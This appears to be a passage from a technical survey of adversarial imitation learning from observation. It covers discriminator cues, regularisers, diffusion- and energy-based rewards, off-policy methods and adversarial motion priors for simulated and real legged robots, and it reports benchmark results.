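A cue that is independent of behaviour can greatly shrink the difference in reward between two moves. For the best discriminator, the ratio $r = D/(1-D)$ is then the product of a ratio for the behaviour and a ratio for the cue. Take two moves with behaviour ratios of 1 and 3. Without a cue, GAIfO's rewards are 0.69 and 1.39. With a cue that is 100 times rarer in the expert's data than in the learner's, they are 0.010 and 0.030. The sum reward, $\log r$, keeps a gap of 1.10 between the moves in theory, but a network that already classifies everything correctly from the cue has almost no training signal left for learning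 about the behaviour.

TRAIL, the remedy from Żołna and colleagues, uses the first ten frames of each episode, in which neither agent has done anything yet. If the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, its training objective changes sign on them, so it unlearns whatever cue it was using. TRAIL also ends the learner's episodes early once they start to score well, which keeps successful behaviour rare in the learner's data. On the task with extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180 out of 200, while GAIL with the same early stopping scored about 30.

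Both of those results relied on random changes to the images, such as cropping and altered brightness. Without them, TRAIL scored only about 10. The early frames also can't reveal a cue that appears later, such as sensor noise that grows when the arm moves.

Sometimes the learner does control the cue. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that the policy may then settle in a part of the state space that matches the cue but contains no meaningful behaviour. It proposes a penalty that steers the discriminator towards features with a stable relation to the label, without requiring a list of the misleading ones.

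### Predicting the next state instead of classifying

*Imitation by Predicting Observations* avoids the classifier altogether. The log ratio for a transition has two parts:

$$\log\frac{\rho_E(s,s')}{\rho_\pi(s,s')} = \log\frac{p_E(s' \mid s)}{p_\pi(s' \mid s)} + \log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)}.$$

The last term compares how often the two agents are in state $s$. If $s$ contains a background that the expert never had, this term is $-\infty$, however well the learner moves next. The paper's method, the future observation reward model (FORM), keeps only the first term. Before imitation starts, one network learns to predict the expert's next state, and during imitation another learns to predict the learner's. The reward is the difference between their log probabilities. This reward follows from minimising the KL divergence between whole sequences of states, in which the starting state cancels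 because no policy can affect it.

Jaegle and colleagues tested this by adding 8 or 16 binary digits to every state and holding them constant through each episode. The expert's digits came from a small pool of patterns, while the learner's could form any pattern. With 8 digits and a pool of 10, at most 4% of the learner's episodes shared a pattern with the expert's. FORM maintained its performance, while GAIfO's score with a gradient penalty dropped considerably. With 16 digits, GAIfO did badly even with a pool of 100, and FORM still did well on most tasks. Neither method used the expert's actions, and GAIfO's discriminator received single states because pairs had brought no benefit.

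FORM's model of the expert also receives the unfamiliar digits, and nothing guarantees that its predictions remain sensible. The model's training likelihood is a poor predictor of how well the learner will imitate, so checking the model means training a policy. Without the added digits, GAIfO with a gradient penalty scored higher than FORM on some tasks, such as a running cheetah (921 against 828) and a standing humanoid (856 against 705).

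### High scores where there is no data

Training constrains the discriminator only near transitions that one of the agents has made. Suppose the expert walks at 1 m/s, the learner at 0.5 m/s, and the discriminator receives only the speed $v$. A network whose raw output is $8(v - 0.75)$ separates the two speeds well. It also gives a score to running, which neither agent has tried:

| Speed | $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ |
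|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s (learner) | 0.12 | 0.13 | −2.13 |
| 1 m/s (expert) | 0.88 | 2.13 | −0.13 |
| 2 m/s (neither) | 0.99995 | 10.0 | −0.00005 |

GAIfO's reward for running at 2 m/s is almost five times its reward for walking like the expert. With $\log D$ as the reward, running gains only 0.13 over walking, because $\log D$ can't rise above zero.

Adversarial training corrects such discriminator errors only after the learner has exploited them. Once the learner starts running, the discriminator trains on those transitions and scores them lower. By then the policy has already moved in the wrong direction, and it may overshoot again in another. Small policy updates limit how far the policy moves before the discriminator is corrected.

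Another protection is to limit the reward itself. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, pass their learned score $S$ through

$$r = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{S - \text{median}}{\text{interquartile range}}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where the median and range come from the learner's latest batch. A typical transition earns 1 and no transition earns more than 2, so an absurdly high score is worth at most twice a typical one. The reward is always positive, though, which brings back the bonus for staying alive.

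Training the discriminator on old data also helps prevent exploitation. Kostrikov and colleagues trained theirs on a buffer of everything the learner had done, chiefly to reduce the amount of practice the learner needed. Suppose half of the buffer consists of old mistakes and the current policy matches the expert perfectly. The best discriminator then gives the current transitions a reward of 1.10 and the old mistakes 0. Without the buffer, those mistakes would no longer be in the training data, and the discriminator could stop giving them a low reward.

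### What the regularisers restrict

A discriminator that perfectly separates the expert from the learner gives almost the same reward to everything the learner does. This saturation is unavoidable when the learner cannot make the expert's transitions, but it can also happen because the learner is still bad at the task. Three common regularisers delay it, each by restricting something different.

A *gradient penalty* limits how steeply the discriminator's output changes near the training data. It adds the squared slope with respect to the input, or the squared difference between the slope and 1, to the discriminator's loss. In experiments by Jaegle and colleagues, GAIfO worked on the humanoid only with the penalty, which raised the score for standing from 4.9 to 856 (the expert scored 906) and the score for walking from 1.2 to 798. The penalty made almost no difference on the simpler two-legged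 walker.

*Spectral normalisation* restricts the discriminator's slope everywhere, including where there is no data. It divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. With the usual activation functions, the whole network then can't stretch distances. If typical inputs from the expert and the learner are 0.5 apart, their raw outputs differ by at most 0.5, so the discriminator can at best assign a probability of 0.56 to one and 0.44 to the other.

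Neither limit depends on whether a feature matters to the task. In the experiments with extra blocks, spectral normalisation helped GAIL slightly but didn't prevent the failure. The discriminator has to detect the red block's position to reward lifting, and a network that can do that can also detect the other blocks' positions.

The *variational bottleneck* restricts how much information the discriminator can use. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, placed an encoder in front of the classifier. It turns each input $x$ into a random code $u$, and training enforces

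$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(E(u \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)\Big] \le I_c.$$

The left side is an upper bound on the information the code contains about the input. Perfectly separating two equally common classes takes one bit, so an $I_c$ below one bit rules out perfect separation.

Peng and colleagues set the KL limit to $I_c = 0.5$. With a one-dimensional code, the encoder could reach this limit by placing the expert's inputs at $+1$ and the learner's at $-1$, with noise of standard deviation 1. About 16% of the codes then fall on the wrong side of zero. The learner's typical transition gets $D = 0.12$ and a reward of 0.13, while one halfway to the expert's gets 0.69, so the learner can still earn more reward by improving. Adding noise without the KL limit worked less well, because the network can enlarge its internal values until the noise no longer matters.

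They tested the regularisers on a simulated humanoid that learned each skill from a single motion-capture clip. The discriminators received states only. The table gives the average error in the joint angles, in radians, over three runs:

| Reward | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, states only | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| With gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
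| With bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| With both | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| *DeepMimic*'s reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck more than halved GAIL's error on every skill except running, where there was little room for improvement. Combined with the gradient penalty, it beat *DeepMimic*'s hand-written reward on the dance and on running. It was also the only adversarial version that learned to run from a rendered video.

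An information bottleneck doesn't stop the discriminator from memorising its training recordings, because whether an input is one of those recordings takes very little information to encode. The bottleneck can make the discriminator less certain, but it doesn't give it a better basis for judging inputs. In the tests with added digits, GAIfO was about as sensitive to the digits with a bottleneck as without one. An easy way to detect memorisation is to keep some demonstrations out of training and compare their scores with those of the training demonstrations, as Żołna and colleagues did.

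### Copying only part of the repertoire

When the recordings contain several behaviours, the learner may imitate one and ignore the others. *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) describes this *mode collapse* as a tendency of adversarial methods. GAIfO's objective, however, penalises it. If the expert passes an obstacle equally often on the left and right, but the learner always goes left, the best discriminator gives the learner a reward of only 0.41 for going left and would give it an unlimited reward for going right.

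However, the learner receives rewards only for what it does, and it never goes right. If the paths in between hit the obstacle, small changes to the policy make things worse, so training can get stuck. Smoothing the discriminator doesn't help much, because the problem is a lack of exploration. An entropy bonus encourages some. The spherical motion prior instead distils expert movements into codes on a sphere, and sampling randomly from the sphere produces varied motion. In tests on a large set of combat recordings, it kept fine detail that other compressed representations lose.

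### Diffusion models as discriminators

Some recent methods replace the ordinary classifier with a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise from data. To train one on transitions, one adds Gaussian noise of random strength $t$ to the next state, and the network $\epsilon_\phi$ predicts the noise $\epsilon$ from the noisy state $s'_t$ and the current state $s$. Its error is

$$L(s,s') = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\phi(s'_t, t \mid s)\big\|^2.$$

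The error is small for transitions like those in the training data and usually larger for others.

Huang and colleagues' method, diffusion imitation from observation (DIFO), also gives the network a label for either the expert or the learner. The discriminator compares the errors under the two labels:

$$D(s,s') = \sigma\big(\lambda\,(L_{\text{learner}} - L_{\text{expert}})\big).$$

With $\lambda = 10$, for instance, errors of 0.5 and 0.3 give $D = 0.88$. The network trains as a classifier and also, on the expert's data, as an ordinary diffusion model. (The paper describes the reward as GAIL's, but the printed formula, $\log(1-D)$, lacks the minus sign and would reward the transitions least like the expert's.)

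DIFO, which needs no expert actions, matched or beat the best other method on all eight tasks, with five runs each. Its advantage was clearest with little data. On a task where a four-legged robot has to cross a maze, DIFO's success rate was about 80% with 200 demonstrations and 70% with 50. The best other method at 200 demonstrations, an adversarial method based on the Wasserstein distance, fell to 20% with 50. With 25 demonstrations, DIFO still succeeded about 20% of the time, while the other methods almost never did.

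In a one-dimensional example, DIFO's reward decreased gradually with distance from the expert's data, while GAIfO's dropped abruptly. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts many noise values is harder to overfit than one that produces a single score. *DiffAIL* (2023) had earlier used a diffusion model's error in the discriminator, but it applied this to state-action pairs, so it needed the expert's actions.

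### Rewards learned before imitation begins

DIFO still trains its discriminator against the learner, so the reward keeps changing. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* by learning the reward from the expert's transitions alone. They add Gaussian noise of several strengths to those transitions and train a network whose slope points from each noisy transition back towards the original. The network's output, called the *energy*, serves as the reward and, in their sign convention, is highest near the expert's data. Strong noise spreads the data out, which gives even a poor learner a useful slope to climb, but the energy describes the expert more precisely when the noise is weak.

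NEAR starts with strong noise and switches to a weaker level when the learner's return has improved by a set percentage. If the return drops far enough, it switches back. Diwan and colleagues compared it with AMP, the adversarial method for motion clips, on a simulated humanoid, with five runs per task. Neither method used actions. The pose errors, measured after aligning the timing of the two motions, were:

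| Motion | Clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

AMP and NEAR performed about equally well with many clips, and AMP was clearly better with only one. AMP's classifier only has to separate the learner from the expert, whereas NEAR has to model the expert's whole distribution. NEAR came closer to the expert's smoothness of motion on four of the six tasks. It also did better when the humanoid had to run to a target in the recorded style, with a task score of 1.74 versus −0.15 for AMP.

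Switching noise levels partly reintroduces the problem of a changing reward. Diwan and colleagues found that the return often dropped at a switch because the narrower reward was poorly defined for some of the learner's transitions. One fixed noise level did as well as switching on walking and running, but switching reduced the error on the crane pose from 1.38 to 0.94.

*Score-matching motion priors* (SMP), which Mu and colleagues introduced in 2025, keep the reward fixed. According to *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026), a diffusion model first learns to predict the noise added to recorded motions. During imitation, SMP adds noise to the learner's motion at a fixed set of strengths and converts the model's error in predicting that noise into a reward.

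### Can the learner exploit a reward that never changes?

The clearest evidence that the learner can exploit the discriminator comes from a version of DIFO without adversarial training. Huang and colleagues trained the diffusion model on demonstrations, froze it and used $-L(s,s')$ as the reward. The learner did poorly on most tasks, with closing a drawer the main exception. They attributed this to exploitation, since a policy can search for transitions that the frozen model denoises easily but that look nothing like the expert's. Poor results alone can't rule out a simpler explanation, such as a reward too flat to learn from. But adversarial training would correct an exploited reward, which a frozen model cannot do.

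A fixed reward can fail even if it is based on the expert's exact transition frequencies. Suppose the expert stands still 10% of the time and otherwise walks through a cycle of 100 transitions, each occurring 0.9% of the time. If the reward is the log of these frequencies, standing earns −2.3 per step and walking earns −4.7, so the best policy is to stand still forever. GAIfO's optimal discriminator would give a learner that always stood still only 0.095 per step, and far more for any walking step it tried.

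Something similar may explain a failure that Diwan and colleagues observed with both NEAR and AMP. If the recordings contain many transitions both from $s$ to $s'$ and from $s'$ back to $s$, the learner tends to settle on poor behaviour. Rocking between two poses would consist entirely of transitions that the expert made. An adversarial reward should fall as the rocking becomes more common than in the recordings, but AMP's results suggest this correction doesn't always work.

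Older fixed rewards have the same limitation. Zare and colleagues describe soft Q imitation learning, which gives a reward of 1 for every demonstrated transition and 0 for everything else. They also describe methods that reward the learner for staying close to the expert's state-action pairs, and others that penalise it where an ensemble of cloned policies disagrees. All of these methods use the expert's actions. Their fixed rewards encourage the learner to return to familiar states, but not to visit those states in the right proportions.

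The missing part is a term that depends on the learner's own behaviour. Adding the entropy of the learner's transitions to the fixed reward gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\big[\log \rho_E(s,s')\big] + H\big(\rho_\pi(s,s')\big) = -\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E),$$

which is highest when the two occupancies match. In the example, a learner that only stands has an entropy of zero and a total of −2.3, while one that matches the expert gets 0. But this entropy changes with the policy and has to come from the learner's data, so the reward moves again. The ordinary bonus for random actions is easier to compute, but it doesn't measure how varied the resulting transitions are.

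FORM includes such a term in its model of the learner. Flow-matched motion priors (FMP), the method of Zou and colleagues, do something comparable with *optimal transport*, which finds the cheapest way to match one set of samples to another. FMP matches the learner's recent motions to the expert's and trains a network whose slope points along the matches. It then subtracts a term computed by matching the learner's motions to each other. The network trains again after every batch of experience:

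| Reward | Uses the learner's data in training | Changes during imitation |
|---|---|---|
| SMP | No | No |
| NEAR | No | Only when the noise level switches |
| FORM | For one of its two models | Yes |
| DIFO | Yes | Yes |
| FMP | Yes | Yes |

None of these methods needs the expert's actions.

Zou and colleagues also found that correct slopes aren't enough when the data form separate clusters, because the policy learns from the scores, and the slopes within each cluster don't determine which cluster scores higher. They therefore trained the network on score differences as well. Matching can also fail if the reward is for closeness to the average of the matched expert poses. If a leg swings forward in one recording and back in another, it hangs straight down in the average pose, so the learner gets the most reward by barely moving it.

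A simulated Unitree G1 was trained with FMP for 50 million time steps, without a separate reward for speed. The robot walked at 0.73 m/s when episodes started from recorded poses. When they started from a default standing pose, far from the recorded motion, it walked at 0.34 m/s and fell 129 times in 1,024 test episodes. Without the training along the matched paths, it fell 243 times. Each setting had only one training run, so the difference in falls could partly be luck.

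## How much data does the method need, and does it work on real robots?

Adversarial imitation from observation needs few demonstrations but a lot of training. GAIfO learned to control simulated walking robots from 20 or fewer demonstrations. Zou and colleagues' simulated G1 trained for 50 million time steps. A physical robot that acts 50 times a second would have to run nonstop for more than 11 days to collect that much experience.

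The number of demonstrations slightly understates how many examples the method sees, because one recording of a steady gait can contain dozens of nearly identical strides. Tasks with more varied situations need more recordings, as DIFO's maze results suggest.

GAIfO needs a lot of practice because it is *on-policy*, which means that each update uses only data from the current policy. The learner has to discard its old data and collect more in each round. At 1,000 steps a round, as in the original experiments, a thousand rounds use a million steps. *Off-Policy Imitation Learning from Observations* adds that the learner needs even more practice when the demonstrations lack actions, because it has to explore more to make up for the missing guidance.

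### Reusing old experience

*Off-policy* methods store the learner's transitions in a replay buffer and train on them many times. Discriminator-Actor-Critic does this by simply using the buffer in place of the learner's current data. Its discriminator then estimates the ratio $\rho_E/\rho_R$, where $\rho_R$ is the buffer's occupancy, although the objective calls for $\rho_E/\rho_\pi$. OPOLO corrects for the difference. It starts from the identity

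$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\rho_R(s,s')}{\rho_E(s,s')}\right] + \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,s') \,\|\, \rho_R(s,s')\big).$$

The first term is small when the learner makes transitions that are common in the expert's data and rare in the buffer. A discriminator trained on those two datasets can estimate this term. The second term penalises the learner for straying from the buffer. By the chain rule for KL divergences, it is at most $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_R(s,a))$, because the policy and the buffer share dynamics. OPOLO replaces this divergence with a larger, quadratic one that is easier to estimate from small batches, then minimises the resulting upper bound.

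The bound still contains averages over the current policy's occupancy, which would require new data. For any function $Q(s,a)$, however,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')\big] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_0,a_0)\big],$$

because each step's $\gamma Q(s',a')$ cancels the next step's $Q(s,a)$ and only the first step remains. Using this identity, and assuming that both the policy and the dynamics are deterministic, the problem becomes

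$$\max_\pi \min_Q\; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_0,a_0)\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_R}\Big[\big(r(s,s') + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

with $r = \log(\rho_E/\rho_R)$ and with $a_0$ and $a'$ chosen by the current policy. Everything here can be computed from the buffer and a list of starting states, so the policy can improve without collecting new data for each update. In practice, OPOLO uses GAIfO's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, because it worked better, so the derivation only approximately describes the algorithm that the researchers tested.

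They gave it four expert trajectories on each of five simulated tasks and averaged over five runs. DACfO in the table is Discriminator-Actor-Critic with transitions in place of state-action pairs:

| Task | OPOLO | DACfO | Behavioral cloning from observation | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,337 | 7,036 | 3,881 | 7,562 |
| Hopper | 3,517 | 3,523 | 1,846 | 3,590 |
| Walker | 3,803 | 3,033 | 421 | 3,753 |
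| Swimmer | 257 | 185 | 257 | 260 |
| Ant | 5,784 | 4,921 | 1,530 | 5,545 |

GAIfO learned far more slowly, and on HalfCheetah and Ant it barely improved early in training. DACfO came close to OPOLO on HalfCheetah and Hopper without any correction, so most of the reduction in data needed on those tasks must come from the buffer. The correction may explain OPOLO's lead on Walker and Swimmer. Removing OPOLO's inverse action model slowed learning slightly but had little effect on most final scores.

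### Fitting a simple model of the dynamics

A learner can also save practice by learning to predict what its actions will do. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2021), in *DEALIO*, fitted a separate linear model for each time step,

$$s_{t+1} \approx F_t \begin{bmatrix} s_t \\ a_t \end{bmatrix} + f_t .$$

A series of linear models can describe small variations on one movement of a robot arm, though a single linear model can't describe everything the arm does. With these models and a quadratic cost, a classical method called the linear-quadratic regulator can compute the best controller directly. An ordinary discriminator isn't quadratic, so Torabi and colleagues used a network that outputs the coefficients of a quadratic function of $s$ and $s'$.

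The regulator needs a cost on actions, and the linear model converts the discriminator's cost into one. For the point on a line whose motor has a gain of 0.5, the model is $s' = s + 0.5a$. If the discriminator's cost is $(s'-1)^2$, substituting the model gives $(s+0.5a-1)^2$. From $s=0$, the cost is lowest at $a=2$, a command that GAIfO would have to find by trial and error. DEALIO then makes a further trial-and-error update to account for the part of the cost that the quadratic approximation misses.

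On four simulated tasks, including putting a peg in a hole and opening a door, DEALIO learned from far fewer trajectories than GAIfO and reached higher final scores. Each task used 20 demonstrations and ten runs. The tests suited DEALIO well, though, because the experts were trained with the same reinforcement learning method, so the learner could represent the expert's controller exactly. Each controller also works only for a specific starting state and goal, which is much less than a walking robot needs.

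### Which states are close to each other?

The Wasserstein distance gives a learner credit for getting close to the expert's states, but someone has to define "close". The usual choice is the straight-line distance between two lists of state variables. By that measure, two points on either side of a thin wall are neighbours, even if the way round is long. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, learned a better measure before imitation began. Their method, LWAIL, has four steps:

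1. The learner acts at random and stores 10,000 pairs of consecutive states.
2. A network learns to predict how often an agent that starts in state $s$ and heads for a goal $z$ will visit another state $s_+$. The prediction has the form $\phi(s)^{\top} T(z)\,\psi(s_+)$.
3. The researchers keep $\phi(s)$, a list of numbers that describes where an agent can get to from $s$, and freeze it.
4. A discriminator $g$ learns to give high scores to the expert's pairs $(\phi(s),\phi(s'))$ and low scores to the learner's, with a gradient penalty. The learner's reward is $1/(1+e^{-g})$. (The paper trains the opposite sign, $f=-g$.)

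Two states on opposite sides of a wall lead to different places in the next few steps, so their $\phi$ values should differ. The policy trains off-policy.

Every method in the next table had one expert trajectory and a million steps of practice, which would take 5.6 hours at 50 steps a second. The scores are averages over five runs:

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | Ant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
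| GAIfO | 59 | 30 | 53 | 13 | 39 |
| OPOLO | 99 | 59 | 37 | 129 | 81 |
| DIFO | 99 | 79 | 99 | 93 | 93 |
| LWAIL without $\phi$ | 108 | 86 | 62 | 41 | 74 |
| LWAIL | 109 | 90 | 107 | 91 | 99 |
| Expert | 113 | 88 | 107 | 117 | 106 |

One recording was therefore enough to match the expert on two tasks and come close on a third. The learned measure made the most difference on Walker2D and Ant. LWAIL's lead over DIFO is less certain, because another set of LWAIL runs in the same paper averaged 96.

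The learned measure mattered more in a maze with a randomly shifted starting state. Without it, a small shift cut the score from 118 to −17, while the full method still scored 143. Random practice may be less informative in a task such as lifting a cup, because an arm moving at random will rarely grasp the cup.

### Planning with the discriminator

The methods so far use the discriminator only during training. Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, keep using it afterwards. Their method, MPAIL, has no policy network. At every time step, a planner chooses the action as follows:

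1. It samples many short sequences of actions.
2. A model of the dynamics predicts the states that each sequence would lead to.
3. Each sequence gets a total $R$, the sum of the rewards $\log D - \log(1-D)$ along the way plus a learned estimate of the reward after the last predicted state.
4. The planner averages the sequences with weights proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ favours the best ones more strongly. It carries out the first action of the average and then plans again.

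The discriminator trains on the resulting transitions, as in GAIfO. If the learner reaches an unfamiliar state, the planner can search for a way back, whereas a policy network can only output what it learned for similar states.

Han and colleagues tested this on a small radio-controlled car. They recorded one lap trajectory from the real car, with only its position and velocity, trained in simulation and then ran the result on the car. The baseline they call GAIL received transitions without actions, so it was in effect GAIfO. A third method trained in the same way as this baseline but used a planner on the real car. The errors are distances from the demonstrated path over each method's best five laps:

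| Method | Mean error | Largest error | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIfO-style policy | 0.56 m | 1.29 m | 0.37 m/s |
| Same reward, planner added afterwards | 0.37 m | 1.28 m | 0.30 m/s |
| MPAIL | 0.17 m | 0.76 m | 0.70 m/s |
| Expert | – | – | 1.0 m/s |

Adding a planner reduced the mean error without changing the reward, so the discriminator had learned something that the policy wasn't using. But the policy had not learned the task reliably even in simulation, so the table is weak evidence of how well such policies transfer to real cars. MPAIL's planner also started with an approximate model of how a car steers, and it needed less than half as much practice as the baseline on a simulated driving task. It had no clear advantage on a pole-balancing task, where it had to learn its model from scratch.

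### Practising on a real arm

In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) trained a learner, MPAIL2, that did all its practice on physical robot arms, starting with untrained networks and using no simulator. MPAIL2 compresses small camera images and other sensor readings into latent states, learns to predict how its actions change those states, and plans using a reward for pairs of consecutive latent states. It trains all its networks from a replay buffer.

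The table gives success rates, averaged over three training runs per task. Behavioral cloning had the expert's actions, which MPAIL2 did not:

| Task | MPAIL2, best version | MPAIL2, final version | MPAIL2 without planning, best version | Behavioral cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 100% | 62% | 64% | 94% |
| Picking up and placing an object | 82% | 68% | 16% | 12% |
| Putting a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 4% | 34% |

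Learning to pick and place took under 40 minutes, including object resets. After about ten minutes, the arm began retrying missed grasps, while policies trained by behavioral cloning tended to continue with the rest of the movement. A version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic without a learned dynamics model never succeeded on the real arms, so a replay buffer alone was not enough for these image-based tasks.

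The gap between the best and final versions is a practical problem because finding the best one required testing saved copies for success, which isn't always possible. The final version still did far better than cloning at picking and placing, but it did worse than cloning at pushing. A person also had to put the objects back after each attempt, and safety depended on restricting the arm's workspace. A humanoid that falls over while practising is harder to reset and may break.

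### Adversarial motion priors

Researchers usually avoid this problem with legged robots by training them in simulation. The standard discriminator for these robots comes from computer animation. Peng and colleagues introduced it in 2021 in *AMP* (adversarial motion priors) to make simulated characters perform tasks in the style of recorded motion.

AMP replaces GAIfO's cross-entropy loss with a squared error. Its $D(s,s')$ is a score that can take any value, not a probability. Training aims for a score of 1 on the expert's transitions and −1 on the learner's:

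$$\min_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[(D-1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\big[(D+1)^2\big] + \frac{w}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\|\nabla D\|^2\big].$$

The last term is a gradient penalty with $w = 10$. The learner's reward is

$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\big(0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\big).$$

This reward is closely related to GAIfO's. Without the gradient penalty, the best discriminator gives a score of $2p-1$, where $p=\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$ is the output of GAIfO's best discriminator. The reward is then $1-(1-p)^2$, which is 0 for a transition that the expert never makes, 0.75 for one that both agents make equally often, and 1 for one that only the expert makes.

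The reward is highest at $D=1$ and falls at higher scores, which gives some protection against exploitation. Suppose the score rises linearly from −1 at the learner's speed of 0.5 m/s to 1 at the expert's speed of 1 m/s. At 2 m/s the score is 5 and the reward is 0, whereas GAIfO's reward would keep rising.

The gradient penalty applies only to the expert's data. It flattens the discriminator's score there, so a learner that reaches the expert's motion gains less by overshooting. In Peng and colleagues' ablations, the penalty was the most important part of the design. Without it, performance fluctuated widely and the final motion had visible flaws. The discriminator's input, which includes joint angles, hand and foot positions, and velocities, also mattered. Without the velocities, a character that was supposed to roll along the ground tended to lie in a fixed pose, even though two consecutive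 poses should in principle be enough to work out the speed.

AMP copies single clips well, but usually less accurately than *DeepMimic*'s hand-written tracking reward. The tracking reward gave a lower pose error on 18 of 20 motions. For walking, the average joint was 1.8 cm out of place with tracking and 3.0 cm with AMP. AMP also failed to learn a front flip and shuffled forwards instead.

### How a task reward changes what the learner imitates

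AMP's main use is to combine the style reward with a reward for a task:

$$r = w_{\text{task}}\,r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{style}}\,r_{\text{style}}.$$

Peng and colleagues set both weights to 0.5. Training then no longer drives the learner to match the expert's occupancy, because it can earn more reward by choosing the recorded movements that suit the task.

Suppose half the recorded transitions are walking and half are running, and the command is to run. If the learner always runs, $p$ is $0.5/(0.5+1) = 1/3$ on a running transition, so the style reward is 0.56. A walking transition would earn the full style reward of 1, because the learner never makes one. With the style reward alone, the learner would therefore start to walk some of the time. If running also earns a task reward of 1 and walking earns none, weighting the two rewards equally gives 0.78 for running and 0.50 for walking, so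 the learner keeps running. With a task weight below about 0.31, walking would earn more, and the learner would sometimes walk despite the command.

The demonstrations don't have to show the full task. In one experiment, a character learned to walk up to a target and punch it from clips that showed either walking or punching, but never both. The demonstrations still limit what the learner can do. A character that had to move at commanded speeds of 1 to 5 m/s reached 90% of the maximum task reward when trained on 434 seconds of walking, jogging and running. When trained only on walking clips, it reached 46% because it never ran.

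### From simulation to real legs

Peng and colleagues' characters needed 100 to 300 million time steps each. At 30 actions a second, that is 39 to 116 days of continuous movement, but the simulation took 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores. Graphics processors have since made simulation much faster. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022), Escontrela, Peng and colleagues trained a four-legged A1 robot on 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd. Training took 4 billion steps, or about 4.2 years of movement, spread across 5,280 parallel simulations. One graphics processor completed this in 16 hours, about 2,300 times faster than real time.

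The style reward had a weight of 0.65 and replaced 13 hand-written reward terms. *PALo* (2025), a paper on four-legged robots, points out that such terms take a lot of tuning and can have loopholes of their own. With only the task reward, Escontrela and colleagues' simulated robot moved by vibrating its legs so violently that the behaviour could not be tried on the real robot. With the style reward added, the real robot followed speed commands and switched from a pace at 0.8 m/s to a trot at 1.7 m/s. In simulation, the robot used less energy for the distance travelled with the style reward than with the hand-written terms.

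Training in simulation is useful only if the policy still works outside the simulator. Escontrela and colleagues varied the simulated friction, body mass and motor strength at random, so the policy couldn't rely on exact values. A motion prior should help too, because a policy that moves like a real dog has fewer chances to exploit errors in the simulated physics.

In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8-metre humanoid to sprint using 268 seconds of human motion capture, retargeted to the robot's body. Training took about 15 hours on eight GPUs. A lightened version of the robot then ran 100 metres in 14 seconds, averaging 7.14 m/s, without any real-world training. When commanded to run at 5.5 m/s, the robot leaned more than 25° into its turns.

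Unlike the original AMP, this system gives its discriminators windows of four frames, trains them with a Wasserstein loss, and uses separate ones for standing, turning on the spot, walking and running. The separate discriminators were necessary. When Huang and colleagues used one for all four skills, the simulated robot almost stopped turning on the spot. It rotated at 0.08 radians per second instead of the commanded 0.6 and kept both feet on the ground 97% of the time, compared with 33% in the recordings.

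The single discriminator had no access to the command, and the recordings include standing still, so standing still earned about as much style reward as turning. Turning correctly therefore earned only 0.03 more reward per step than not turning. Separate discriminators raised that margin to at least 0.10. The failure occurred because the style reward didn't depend on whether the robot was imitating the right skill, although it looks like mode collapse.

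At top speed, the robot had little spare strength. In simulated tests, it recovered from every push at 5.5 m/s but from only 56% of backward pushes at 6.5 m/s. At still higher speeds, its gait drifted from the recordings as it lowered its body and exaggerated its arm swings.

The policy in *DAMP* also worked on rough ground. It controlled a real N2 humanoid that climbed stairs and ramps and completed the 100-metre obstacle course at the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games. Its training combined a motion prior with a method for estimating the robot's state from noisy sensors, and both probably contributed to these results.

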